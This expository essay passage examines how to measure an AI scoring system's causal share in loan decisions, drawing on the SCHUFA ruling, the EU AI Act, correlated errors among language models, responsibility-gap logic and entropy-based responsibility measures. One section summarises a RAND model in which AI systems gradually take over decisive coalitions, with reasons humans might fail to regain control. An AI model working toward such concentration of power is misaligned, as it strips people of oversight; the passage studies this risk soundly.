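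Lehner and Yeo compare each decision with the one the same person would have made without the AI system. If the two differ, they count the system as having caused the decision. A counterfactual hit is a correct decision that the person would have got wrong unaided, and a counterfactual miss is a wrong decision that the person would have got right. If M stops an applicant who would have repaid, the refusal is a counterfactual miss only if the officers would otherwise have lent to her. If they would have turned her down anyway, the refusal is still wrong, but M didn't cause it.

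An AI system's measured contribution can be much larger when the question is how often it changed decisions than when the question is how much it improved them. In a hypothetical example, clinicians use AI to read cancer scans, and it changes 19.5 percent of their diagnoses. It turns 11.5 percent of all diagnoses from wrong to right and 8 percent from right to wrong, so accuracy rises by only 3.5 points, from 76.5 to 80 percent.

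People also notice a system's misses more often than its hits. Lehner and Yeo assume that reviews identify 80 percent of the cancers missed because of the system, but only 1 percent of those found because of it, since people rarely investigate a correct diagnosis. Counting only patient outcomes, the clinic's expected utility rises from 0.18 without the system to 0.40 with it. When they add a penalty for the misses that people discover, it falls to 0.15. Nearly all of that drop comes from one patient in a hundred. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a clinic could reasonably stop using a system that helps its patients.

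Similarly, a bank can see when an applicant approved by M defaults, but it rarely learns whether someone M stopped from getting a loan would have repaid. Lehner and Yeo describe the same problem with COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending and informs parole decisions. They imagine a more accurate algorithm replacing it. People would discover a difference only if the new algorithm led to the release of someone COMPAS would have advised against releasing, and that person then committed a serious crime. If parole boards saw both recommendations, people could also discover the crimes that the new algorithm would have prevented.

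### Which step is the decision?

An applicant might ask about M's score, the officers' votes or the letter of refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to choose between such steps in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA produces scores that estimate how likely people are to do something, such as repay a loan. OQ asked for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her what it was and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

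Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. If the lender's decision was the only one, SCHUFA's automated scoring fell outside the article.

The Court held that producing the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also reasoned that treating the score only as preparation would leave a gap in protection. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or got one from the lender, which would generally not have had the information.

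The second argument is a stronger reason than the first for choosing the earlier step. A high rate of refusals after low scores doesn't show how much the scores matter. Two banks that use the advice procedure could both refuse 99 percent of the time when M recommends and votes for refusal, even though M's total effect differs greatly between them. At the first bank, the officers follow M with probability 0.8, as in the earlier calculation, and M's total effect is 98 percentage points. At the second, the officers ignore M and each reject nine files in ten. That bank still refuses 81 percent of the time when M recommends and votes for approval, so M's total effect there is only 18 points. Lenders that use SCHUFA's scores may well resemble the first bank, but the refusal rate alone can't establish that.

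The judgment also leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq raises the questions of what "draws strongly" means in practice and which features of a lender's process would show strong reliance.

The EU's AI Act has a test that sounds more like a counterfactual one. The Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3), which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) quotes, exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must perform at least one of these tasks:

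- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions by the type of task, without separately assessing how much risk a system poses. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is procedural, but ranking material or labelling it "useful" or "less useful" is probably not. Giving an official the relevant legal provisions can be preparatory, but making a specific recommendation on a case cannot, because under the draft the recommendation plays a decisive role.

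M's recommendation would therefore count as decisive even at the bank where both officers ignore it. This makes sense because providers must apply the rule before anyone uses the system, when nobody knows how officers will respond. But it means a high-risk label is not evidence that a system changed any particular decision.

That test would probably not apply to a system like M, because the exemption is unavailable to any system that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. M would be high-risk in the panel, the chain and the advice procedure, and adding a human reviewer would not change that. The draft also covers scores that a credit agency passes to another company, so an agency could not avoid the classification by arguing that its clients make the decisions.

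These rules are not yet in force for credit scoring. They will start to apply to the listed uses on 2 December 2027, more than a year later than originally planned, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The guidelines were open for consultation until 23 June 2026, with a final version to follow, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission points out that the guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

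An early step can also shape a decision without scoring anyone. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, gives the example of public consultations. A government consulting on a policy may receive a very large number of responses, which staff or an AI system must sort by theme. Choosing the main themes of a response takes judgement and loses information. The themes then shape the account officials receive, and so the options that seem reasonable to them.

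For example, suppose the sorting leaves officials with options X and Y, although a different set of themes would also have suggested Z, and they choose X. If the decision is only that final choice, the officials made it, since they could have chosen Y. If the decision includes the sorting, the AI system's contribution depends on whether they would have chosen Z if it had been offered. If they would have chosen X anyway, the system changed their options but not the policy.

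benjosaur offers this as an argument and gives no data on how often sorting changes a policy. The baseline matters here too, because human staff would also interpret and discard things, and two teams might produce different themes. benjosaur acknowledges this in a footnote, which argues that a different policy in one case does not prove that people lost any control. The more precise claim is that using AI changes the range of policies that the process tends to produce.

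### Who chooses the question?

One way to choose among these questions is by the purpose of the inquiry. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "decision" in light of Article 22's aim of protecting people from the risks of automated processing, which supported treating the earlier step as the decision.

The right baseline can also depend on the purpose of the question, especially when someone has a choice to make. A bank thinking of switching M off should compare it with two officers voting under whatever rule the bank would then adopt. A bank choosing between M and an older scoring rule should compare it with that rule. Neither bank would learn much from reversing M's votes, because nobody would install a system that always did the opposite of M. Reversing M's vote is the right comparison if M rejected the applicant because of a data error and would have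 approved her with the correct figure.

People with different purposes can reach different verdicts about the same decision. After a 2–1 refusal, the bank can compare M with a scoring rule that would also have rejected the applicant and report that M made no difference. The applicant can consider what would have happened if M had voted the other way and report that M's vote decided her case. Both have a reason for their comparison, but both also benefit from the result.

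A rigorous method doesn't remove this problem. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) presents a formal method for investigating an automated system's past decisions by varying them. The investigator usually first chooses which moment to vary, based on a prior view of which ones were critical to the harm. Even if every later step is sound, an investigator who starts with the officers' vote may never examine M's recommendation.

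The AI Act gives a system's provider some power over the question as well, because classification depends on the purpose the provider describes. But under the European Commission's draft, a provider can't escape the high-risk category by excluding a use in its terms of service while promoting it elsewhere. It also can't escape by splitting one system into harmless-looking parts, because the parts are assessed together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

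The choice of question can also favour one side without anyone intending it. About a week before the Cruise accident, a study found that the company's taxis caused 94 percent fewer accidents than comparable human drivers. After the accident, California withdrew Cruise's licence and General Motors, its owner, took the taxis off the road everywhere. Lehner and Yeo attribute this to the belief that a human driver would not have dragged the pedestrian. That belief and the study's finding may both be true, because the belief concerns a single accident and the study concerns the overall rate.

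Lehner and Yeo also expect experts to overestimate how well they would have done without an AI system, particularly once they know the outcome. A loan officer who followed M in approving a bad loan may sincerely believe that she would have refused it on her own. Relying on her belief would misclassify an error that she and M shared as a counterfactual miss.

A purpose can determine which question to ask, but when people have different purposes, something else must decide whose should prevail. A law can do this for a particular right, as Article 22 did for OQ's. Without such a law, the bank should choose its event, baseline and stage before it knows the results, and report any reasonable alternative that would reverse the verdict.

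Sometimes the verdict is the same whichever baseline we choose. In a 3–0 panel refusal, the officers' two rejections are enough to refuse the application whether we reverse M's vote, replace M, or remove it under either rule for two voters. The bank can then report that M's vote made no difference to the refusal without having picked a convenient baseline.

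## What changes when agents are counted as groups?

Changing M's vote would not overturn a 3–0 refusal, because the other two rejections came from people who decided independently. If one of those rejections had come from a second copy of M, changing the model's conclusion would have removed two rejections at once, and the applicant would have got her loan.

### Two seats, one model

Suppose the bank enlarges the panel to five members: officers A, B and C and AI systems M1 and M2. The panel refuses a loan if at least three members reject it. If everybody votes independently, a member is pivotal when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of their 16 voting patterns. Each member's Penrose measure, the probability of being pivotal when all patterns are equally likely, is therefore 3/8.

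If M1 and M2 run the same model on the same file, they always agree and act as one voter with two votes. That voter decides the outcome unless the three officers are unanimous, so its measure is 6/8, or 3/4. An officer is pivotal only when the other two both vote against the model, so each officer's measure falls to 1/4.

M1 and M2 could have decided the same 3/4 of cases if they ran different models and coordinated. Without coordination, the votes of different models sometimes cancel out. The next table still assumes that each vote is equally likely to be a rejection or an approval.

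| How often M1 and M2 agree | Reversing both AI votes changes the result | An officer is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 75% | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| 90% | 0.675 | 0.275 |
| 100% (same model) | 0.750 | 0.250 |

An auditor who tests one seat at a time would miss all of this, because reversing M1's vote while holding M2's fixed changes the result in 3/8 of cases in every row. When both seats run the same model, that test also relies on an impossible case, in which the two copies vote differently on the same file. In a 4–1 refusal with only C in favour of the loan, neither AI seat passes the but-for test alone, but the model that filled both seats does.

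The effect is larger on a smaller panel. If two of the original three seats ran the same model, that model would decide every application and the remaining officer's measure would be zero.

A bloc can also change how often the panel acts. Suppose M1 and M2 run different models and a refusal takes four rejections out of five. With independent votes, 6 of the 32 voting patterns, about 19 percent, produce a refusal. The refusal rate falls to 12.5 percent if the two systems agree to reject together only when both would have rejected, and rises to 37.5 percent if they reject together whenever either would have. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, argued that coalitions inside a body can raise or lower its power to act, depending on how restrictive their internal rules are. He added that power under the rules is not enough to predict behaviour.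 The bank also needs to know how often its two systems actually agree.

### Different models, same mistakes

The bank might try to avoid a bloc by buying M2 from another company, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this helps less than one would expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 language models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first set, compared with the 13 percent expected by chance, and 60 percent on the second, compared with 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A bank that buys the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

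Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, k models carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of items, against roughly 94 percent for independent voters with the same error rates, and the best single model scored 71.8 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

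Some of those errors are debatable. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so a model could be marked wrong for adopting a reasonable minority reading. This objection applies less to the results of Kim and colleagues, whose multiple-choice questions had set answers.

A bank could look for a less similar partner for M. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed the answers that 38 models gave to open-ended prompts. Two texts that compress much better together than apart share patterns, even if they differ in meaning. On separate tests with known answers, the pairs of models whose texts shared the most patterns scored 0.167 for agreement on wrong answers, and those whose texts shared the fewest scored 0.086, where 0 is chance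 and 1 is the maximum. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference to this agreement. The compression test takes little compute, but its link with shared failure is modest, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

None of these experiments used loan files. They also measured errors, whereas an officer's chance of being pivotal depends on votes. Two excellent models would agree on nearly every file because both were right. The second seat would then add little to the panel but do no harm. Shared errors matter more, because the bank presumably added the second seat to catch the first model's mistakes. Officers who trained at the same bank will share some errors too. Kohli's comparable figure for human annotators on the main dataset was about 5.8 effective votes, against 2.2 for the models.

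### When nobody could have prevented it

Redundancy creates a different problem for holding individuals responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates it with two factories on a river. Each has 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish. Under the paper's test, a factory is responsible only if it could have guaranteed the fish's survival whatever the other factory did.

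If the factories decide at the same moment, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other might dump its pollutant. Whenever the fish die, nobody meets the guarantee test and there is a responsibility gap. This holds even if only factory B dumps. B then meets the but-for test but not the guarantee test, because it couldn't rely on A not to dump.

Now suppose A decides first and B sees what A did. If A holds back, B can guarantee that the fish survive, so B is responsible if it dumps. If A dumps, the fish will die whatever B does, and nobody is responsible. Deciding in turn therefore reduces the gap from three combinations of choices to two.

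With only 10 kilograms at each factory, the fish die only if both dump. Either factory could have saved them by not dumping, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov's *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* calls this diffusion, meaning that several agents meet the test for the same outcome. They regard it as a defect because each factory can blame the other.

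The loan chain has both defects. Either M or A could have stopped a bad loan, so responsibility for it is diffuse. When M stops a good application, there is a responsibility gap, because M couldn't have guaranteed the loan by passing the file to A, who might have rejected it, and A never had the chance to approve it. Jiang and Naumov discuss the same structure in death-penalty cases where a prisoner needs the support of both a clemency board and a governor. The gap remains whichever party decides first.

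Sometimes the right order does remove it. In another of their examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man in the same colour. Each has red, white and blue costumes. If they choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so the gap disappears, but responsibility for a mismatch is diffuse. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

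Checking a complicated procedure for these defects is hard. Showing that it has no gap means showing that for every bad combination of choices there is an agent with an action that works for every reaction by later agents. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is complete for the class Π₃, where the 3 is the number of alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is". Ruling out diffusion is complete for the easier class Π₂, and, to their surprise, so is ruling out both defects at once. The difficulty matters mainly for large networks of agents, since a five-seat panel has only 32 voting patterns, which a bank can list.

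### Responsibility for the gap

Jiang and Naumov propose higher-order responsibility as a remedy. An agent is second-order responsible if it could have acted in a way that guaranteed the outcome wouldn't fall into the gap. In the river example with 20 kilograms each, factory A is second-order responsible when it dumps first, because B would have been responsible for any dead fish if A had held back. They compare this to a conference paper that nobody reviews because the chair never assigned it. The chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible.

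A gap can also remain at the second order, and one can then ask who could have prevented it, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, then for every bad outcome some agent is responsible at order n or lower. Checking that no gap remains at order d is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each further order adds two alternations.

In the loan chain, M is second-order responsible for stopping a good application. If M had passed the file, A would have been answerable for any refusal. This result seems sensible and doesn't depend on guessing what A would have done.

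The usual alternative is to hold responsible the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. Suppose three factories each have 20 kilograms to dump. A holds back, and then B and C dump. The smallest such group is B and C, and each can blame the other. Only B is second-order responsible, and Jiang and Naumov conclude that their approach avoids the diffusion of responsibility that comes with groups.

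Second-order responsibility doesn't always fall on a single agent, so the circle of blame can return at that level. Suppose M, A and B vote in turn on a good loan application, each seeing the earlier votes, and M and A reject it. Nobody is responsible at the first order. But if M had approved, A could have guaranteed the loan with a second approval, and if A had approved after M's rejection, B could have guaranteed it. M and A are both second-order responsible because each could have left someone answerable for the outcome.

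### Narrowing someone's options

Another approach gives the group a score without requiring any member to have one. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, developed it for robots and vehicles moving among people. In their grid world, each agent can stay still or move one to four steps in any of four directions, which gives 17 possible moves. They measure how far a group narrows another agent's choice of moves:

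(N₀ − N₁) / N₀,

where N₁ is the number of moves the affected agent actually has, and N₀ is the number it would have if every member of the group had acted as expected. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

In one example, a robot and a pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would still have blocked those moves, so each scores 0 alone. As a pair they have a positive score, which George and colleagues call coupled influence. An agent has solo influence if it has an effect by itself, and mediated influence if it has no effect alone but adds to the effect of others. Their algorithm ranks agents in tiers, with solo and coupled influences at the top and mediated ones below.

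The measure could also apply to advice. Suppose an officer could offer an applicant eight loan products, and M1 and M2 each remove the same three from the officer's screen. Switching off only one system restores none of them, so each scores 0 on its own. Switching off both restores all three, so the pair scores 3/8. An officer who tested each system separately would conclude that neither restricted anything.

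The score depends on the baseline. George and colleagues assume in all their scenarios that the expected behaviour is to stand still. This simplifies the arithmetic, but people on a busy pavement don't expect others to stop dead. For the loan products, the expected behaviour could be to show every product or only those the applicant is eligible for. The second baseline would give a lower score if she didn't qualify for some of the hidden products.

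### When is a group one agent?

M1 and M2 can form a bloc without sharing a goal, just as two thermostats of the same make switch on together in the cold. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a behavioural test for collective agency, which is a stronger condition than forming a bloc. A group counts as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. Its members don't need to share intentions or think about one another.

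They formalise the test with causal games, which are structural causal models in which some variables are agents' decisions. A simpler game with one agent must faithfully represent the detailed game with several, including how behaviour responds to changes. Their example is actor-critic, a common machine learning design. The critic tries to predict how much reward an action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Together they behave like a single agent maximising the actual reward, although neither is doing so individually.

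A test this liberal could count anything as an agent. A stone, for example, acts rationally if every outcome satisfies its goal equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour also changes with its circumstances. They then measure how far different voting mechanisms turn the voters into a collective agent, so collective agency can be a matter of degree.

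Years of identical votes would be weak evidence that the loan panel has a shared goal. The bank could get better evidence by fixing M1's vote at "approve" and observing how M2 votes. If M2 becomes stricter, so that the panel refuses about as many applicants as before, then attributing to the panel a goal for its results predicts this well. If M2 votes exactly as it always has, the bank only has two systems that judge files alike.

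*Five elements of group agency* (2023) argues that a group must do more than act jointly to be an agent. It must act flexibly as its goals require, with its members' acquiescence, and speak through an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, so that it can make commitments and honour them. A bank or the company that developed M can do this, but two copies of M that merely vote alike cannot.

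That demanding standard suits questions about promises and liability. To measure causal contribution, it is enough that a single change to the model would change both votes, whether or not M1 and M2 together count as an agent.

### The RAND model

Panels and screening chains are now common enough that one can ask how decision-making power shifts across a whole organisation or society. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study this using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research institute RAND. A coalition is decisive if, whenever its members agree, the whole group's choice matches theirs. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

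Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking, over time, the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. AI can reduce human agency in three ways. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people deciding. The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices.

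The loan panel gives a small test of these metrics.

| Panel | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | With officers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three officers | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three officers and two AI seats, counted separately | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| The same panel, with both AI seats counted as one model | 4 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Two officers and three AI seats, counted separately | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| The same panel, with all AI seats counted as one model | 1 | 1 | 0 |

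Adding two AI seats to three officers increases both the number and the size of the minimal coalitions, which makes power look more widely spread. But the coalitions' membership shows that the officers have lost power. Any two of them could decide before, and now all three must agree unless an AI seat joins them. Replacing one officer with a third copy of the model then lets the model decide alone. An auditor who counted the copies separately would still find ten minimal coalitions, nine of which include an officer. The metrics' accuracy therefore depends on whether the auditor correctly decides which agents to count as one.

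Agenda control is harder to see in a list of coalitions. In the loan chain, M can refuse a file alone, but an auditor who looks only at the files that reach A will find that A decides everything. The auditor will then list a single minimal coalition, which has the form of the end state and contains only A, a human.

This also means that the end state isn't by definition a loss of human agency. A firm whose owner makes every decision also has one minimal coalition, so we need to know who is in it. The claim that the end state is irreversible also depends on more than the coalitions. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover control: the AI systems would have to hand it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems would be costly and complex. These are plausible predictions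 about institutions. A bank that lets M decide every loan can still reverse course if its directors keep the power to change the rule and some officers still know how to assess an application.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend checking that capacity in advance. They also suggest minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as military applications. The five-seat panel with two AI seats would pass a simple version of this rule because no coalition can decide without an officer. It would pass even if all three officers always copied the model's recommendation. In the interview, Boudreaux proposes monitoring how often people override AI recommendations and how long they have to decide, which would help detect such copying.

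The RAND model is also in tension with the work on responsibility gaps. When one agent makes every decision, it always meets the guarantee test and nobody else does, so the end state has no gap and no diffusion. An organisation that set out only to make one agent answerable for each outcome could therefore move towards the concentration of power that Moon and Boudreaux warn about. One agent can be solely answerable without making every decision, as Ann is for a mismatch when she chooses after Bob and Charles. But someone has to design the procedure both to make one agent answerable and to avoid concentrating power.

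### Should the members divide it?

If M1 and M2 together hide three of eight loan products, the Shapley value would give each of them half of the pair's 3/8 contribution. These shares are useful for dividing a fine between two suppliers. If the whole contribution stayed with the pair, each supplier could blame the other.

But assigning half to each system is misleading as a causal statement, because removing only one would restore none of the lost options. This is one reason Heitzig and Hiller's measures score groups directly. Some information-theoretic methods separate out what agents contribute only in combination, which is called synergy. The bank should report the pair's contribution first and divide it only if someone will use the individual shares.

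The bank also has to decide how to count the agents before it divides influence among them. On the five-seat panel, the Shapley-Shubik index gives each member 1/5 if every seat counts as a separate agent, so the two AI seats together have 2/5. If one model fills both seats and counts as a single agent, it has 1/2 and each of the three officers has 1/6. A developer that wanted to look less influential would therefore prefer to count its copies separately.

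Dividing a group's contribution among its members makes most sense when the members could have acted differently from each other. Officers A and B read the same file and either could have noticed the mistake, so it makes sense to ask what each contributed. Two copies of M with the same settings and the same file could not have differed in this way, so treating them as two contributors counts one judgement twice.

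### One developer, many copies

Copies in different places are less alike, since two banks may use the same model with different instructions, data and cutoffs. Tieman and Markou argue that comparisons between AI agents should cover the complete configuration, including instructions, memory and tools, as well as the model. If one bank's copy rejects an applicant because that bank entered the wrong income, correcting the income changes nothing at the other bank, so the copies count as separate agents for that refusal. If the model itself misreads a certain kind of payslip, one fix by the developer would change the result at every bank that uses the model, so the copies count as one agent for that error.

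The difference matters most to people whom everyone turns down. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all 20 used one model that always produced the same ranking, 75 percent would get none.

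Suppose 20 banks all use M and all refuse the same creditworthy applicant. Any one of them could have prevented her from ending up without a loan by lending to her, so by Jiang and Naumov's test all 20 are responsible, and each can blame the other 19. Counting the 20 copies of M as one shows that the developer could have changed all 20 refusals with a single repair. The banks are still part of the explanation, because each chose to rely on M and could have had an officer read the file.

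## How much of the decision remains the human's own?

An officer who reads every file may still add little to the decisions if she simply agrees with M. In a smaller version of the advice procedure, M makes a recommendation, which officer A is free to ignore, and A alone decides. Douer and Meyer's responsibility quantification model (ResQu) estimates how much of the outcome comes from A alone.

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. An event with probability p has the entropy

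H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.9 this is 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result but will sometimes be wrong.

Let Z be the outcome and Y everything the automated system contributed. The human's share is then

H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know the system's part. If M's recommendation always tells us what the bank will do, nothing remains and A's share is 0. If it doesn't help us predict the outcome at all, A's share is 1.

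Suppose M recommends refusal on half of all files, and A follows the recommendation 90 percent of the time and departs from it at random. The bank then refuses half of all applicants, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once M's recommendation is known, the decision is still split 90–10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A's share is therefore 0.47.

| How often A follows M | A's share | Rise in the chance of refusal when M recommends it |
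|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 points |
| 75% | 0.81 | 50 points |
| 90% | 0.47 | 80 points |
| 95% | 0.29 | 90 points |
| 99% | 0.08 | 98 points |
| 100% | 0 | 100 points |

A's share is 0.47, even though she departed from M on only 10 percent of the files and M's recommendation still moved the chance of refusal from 10 to 90 percent. The share is this high because entropy rises steeply near certainty, so the first few departures add the most to it. It doesn't mean that A decided 47 percent of the files.

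### Mistakes count too

A's departures in this example were random, yet the formula counts them as her contribution. Suppose M is right on 80 percent of files, and three officers each depart from it on 10 percent of files, spread evenly over M's two recommendations. All three have a share of 0.47, but their accuracy differs. The first departs at random and makes the right decision on 74 percent of files. The second departs only when M is wrong and makes the right decision on 90 percent. The third departs only when M is right and makes the right decision on 70 percent.

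Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no internal noise, so they attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the human. This assumption is harmless for the ideal user in their calculations, who departs from the system only when her own evidence justifies it, but real officers also click the wrong button and judge the same file differently on different days.

Random departures from M still come from A, so they belong in her causal share, but this means a high share is not evidence of human judgement. A software fault that reversed one recommendation in ten would produce the same 0.47. To distinguish judgement from random departures, the bank could slip some old files back into A's queue. If she departs from M on the same files again, something in those files probably explains it. If she departs on different ones, much of her share is noise.

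The formula can also understate A's contribution. Suppose she never sees M's recommendations, but her decisions match 90 percent of them because both notice the same bad debts. Her share is still 0.47, although reversing M's recommendations would change none of her decisions. This happens because the formula measures only association, so her share includes only the part of her decisions that M's recommendations do not predict.

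The other 0.53 is therefore not M's own share. If we apply the same formula starting with A's choice instead, M's unique share is zero, because her choice is the outcome and leaves no uncertainty about it. Douer and Meyer describe their measure as the human's "unique" contribution, and it is safest not to treat the remainder as the machine's.

### Rectangles and a coloured light

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality inspectors who used the length of a rectangle on a screen to decide whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. An automated system also classified each item, and a small square on the screen turned red for defective or green for intact.

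The experimenters controlled how well people and systems could tell the items apart. Detection sensitivity measures this ability as the distance between the averages of the two kinds of item, in standard deviations. Half of the students had a sensitivity of 1 and half had 2.3. Every student worked with both a weak system (sensitivity 1), which classified 69 percent of items correctly, and a strong one (sensitivity 2.3), which classified 87 percent correctly.

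Each student judged 100 items with each system, and only the second 50 counted. They gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one. Afterwards they rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. Douer and Meyer compared these ratings with the share the model predicted for an ideal user and the share they measured from the students' choices.

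| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

As the model predicts, a better system lowered the student's share and a better student raised it. The large error came from weak students with a strong system, who contributed almost four times as much as they should have. Together with the system they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, but the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. Douer and Meyer attribute the excess contribution to the students overestimating their own ability. The students' extra share made the results worse, which is a real example of the problem with random departures.

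A second experiment, with 30 weak students, repeated this condition and measured the students' share at 43 percent. It also tested a system with the same sensitivity but a different threshold, which caught 99.6 percent of defective items but flagged 65 percent of intact ones. The model predicted that the students' share would rise to 73 percent with this system, because its threshold no longer matched how they weighed the two kinds of mistake. The measured share was 85 percent.

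Across the six conditions, the measured averages had a correlation of 0.98 with the predicted averages and 0.94 with the self-ratings. The model and the students therefore put the conditions in roughly the right order, but both could still have misjudged the size of the contribution. The correlation can be high even when a prediction is 12 percent and the measurement is 46 percent. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students judged their contribution "quite accurately", but a rating from 1 to 7 has no natural equivalent as a percentage. The ratings also depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed.

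The top of the scale is also hard to interpret. A strong student who completely ignored the strong system would have had a share of a little under 80 percent, not 100, because two good judges often agree. The measured 60 percent is therefore closer to complete independence than it looks.

The experiments predate today's AI systems. The students in them saw a red square with no reasons attached, whereas a language model can write a persuasive paragraph in favour of refusing a loan. The students, most of them engineering undergraduates, also learned after every item whether they had been right, while a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. The experiments are good evidence that people rely more on a better system when they can see how good it is, but they don't show what share of the decision a bank's loan officers have now.

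### One decision, looked at afterwards

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes three measures of human responsibility for past events. The first applies the original formula to the records of a person and a system that have worked together many times. The other two concern a single decision that the person made with the system's help. They set the person's contribution to zero if the system acted by itself, as when a car brakes automatically.

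For a single decision, one measure asks how much of the information came from the person. It compares three estimates: one based only on the system's output, one based only on what the person observed, and one that combines both in the best possible way. The person's share is

D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, person)],

where D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability estimates and 1 for estimates with no overlap. If the combined estimate is the same as the system's, the person added nothing and her share is 0.

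Their numerical example can be applied to a loan. Suppose one applicant in five defaults, and M predicts that this applicant will. Given M's error rates, the prediction raises the probability of default to 72 percent. Based on the file, A estimates only 1 percent. The best combination of the two is 8 percent, which is much closer to A's estimate, so A's share of the information is 79 percent, even though M is usually more accurate. A grants the loan, and the applicant defaults.

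The remaining measure is how reasonable A's action was, given everything she knew. Its formula is

e^(U(chosen) − U(best)),

where U is an action's expected value. In the example, a correct decision is worth 10, refusing a good applicant costs 10 and lending to a bad one costs 20. Lending then has an expected value of 7.6 and refusing −8.4. A's decision scores 1, the maximum, despite the default. Refusing would have scored almost 0.

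An investigator needs both A's share of the information and the reasonableness score for her action. If A had ignored the file and refused the loan because M recommended it, her share of the information would still be 79 percent, because that measure describes what an ideal reasoner would have done with the evidence, but her action would have scored close to 0 for reasonableness.

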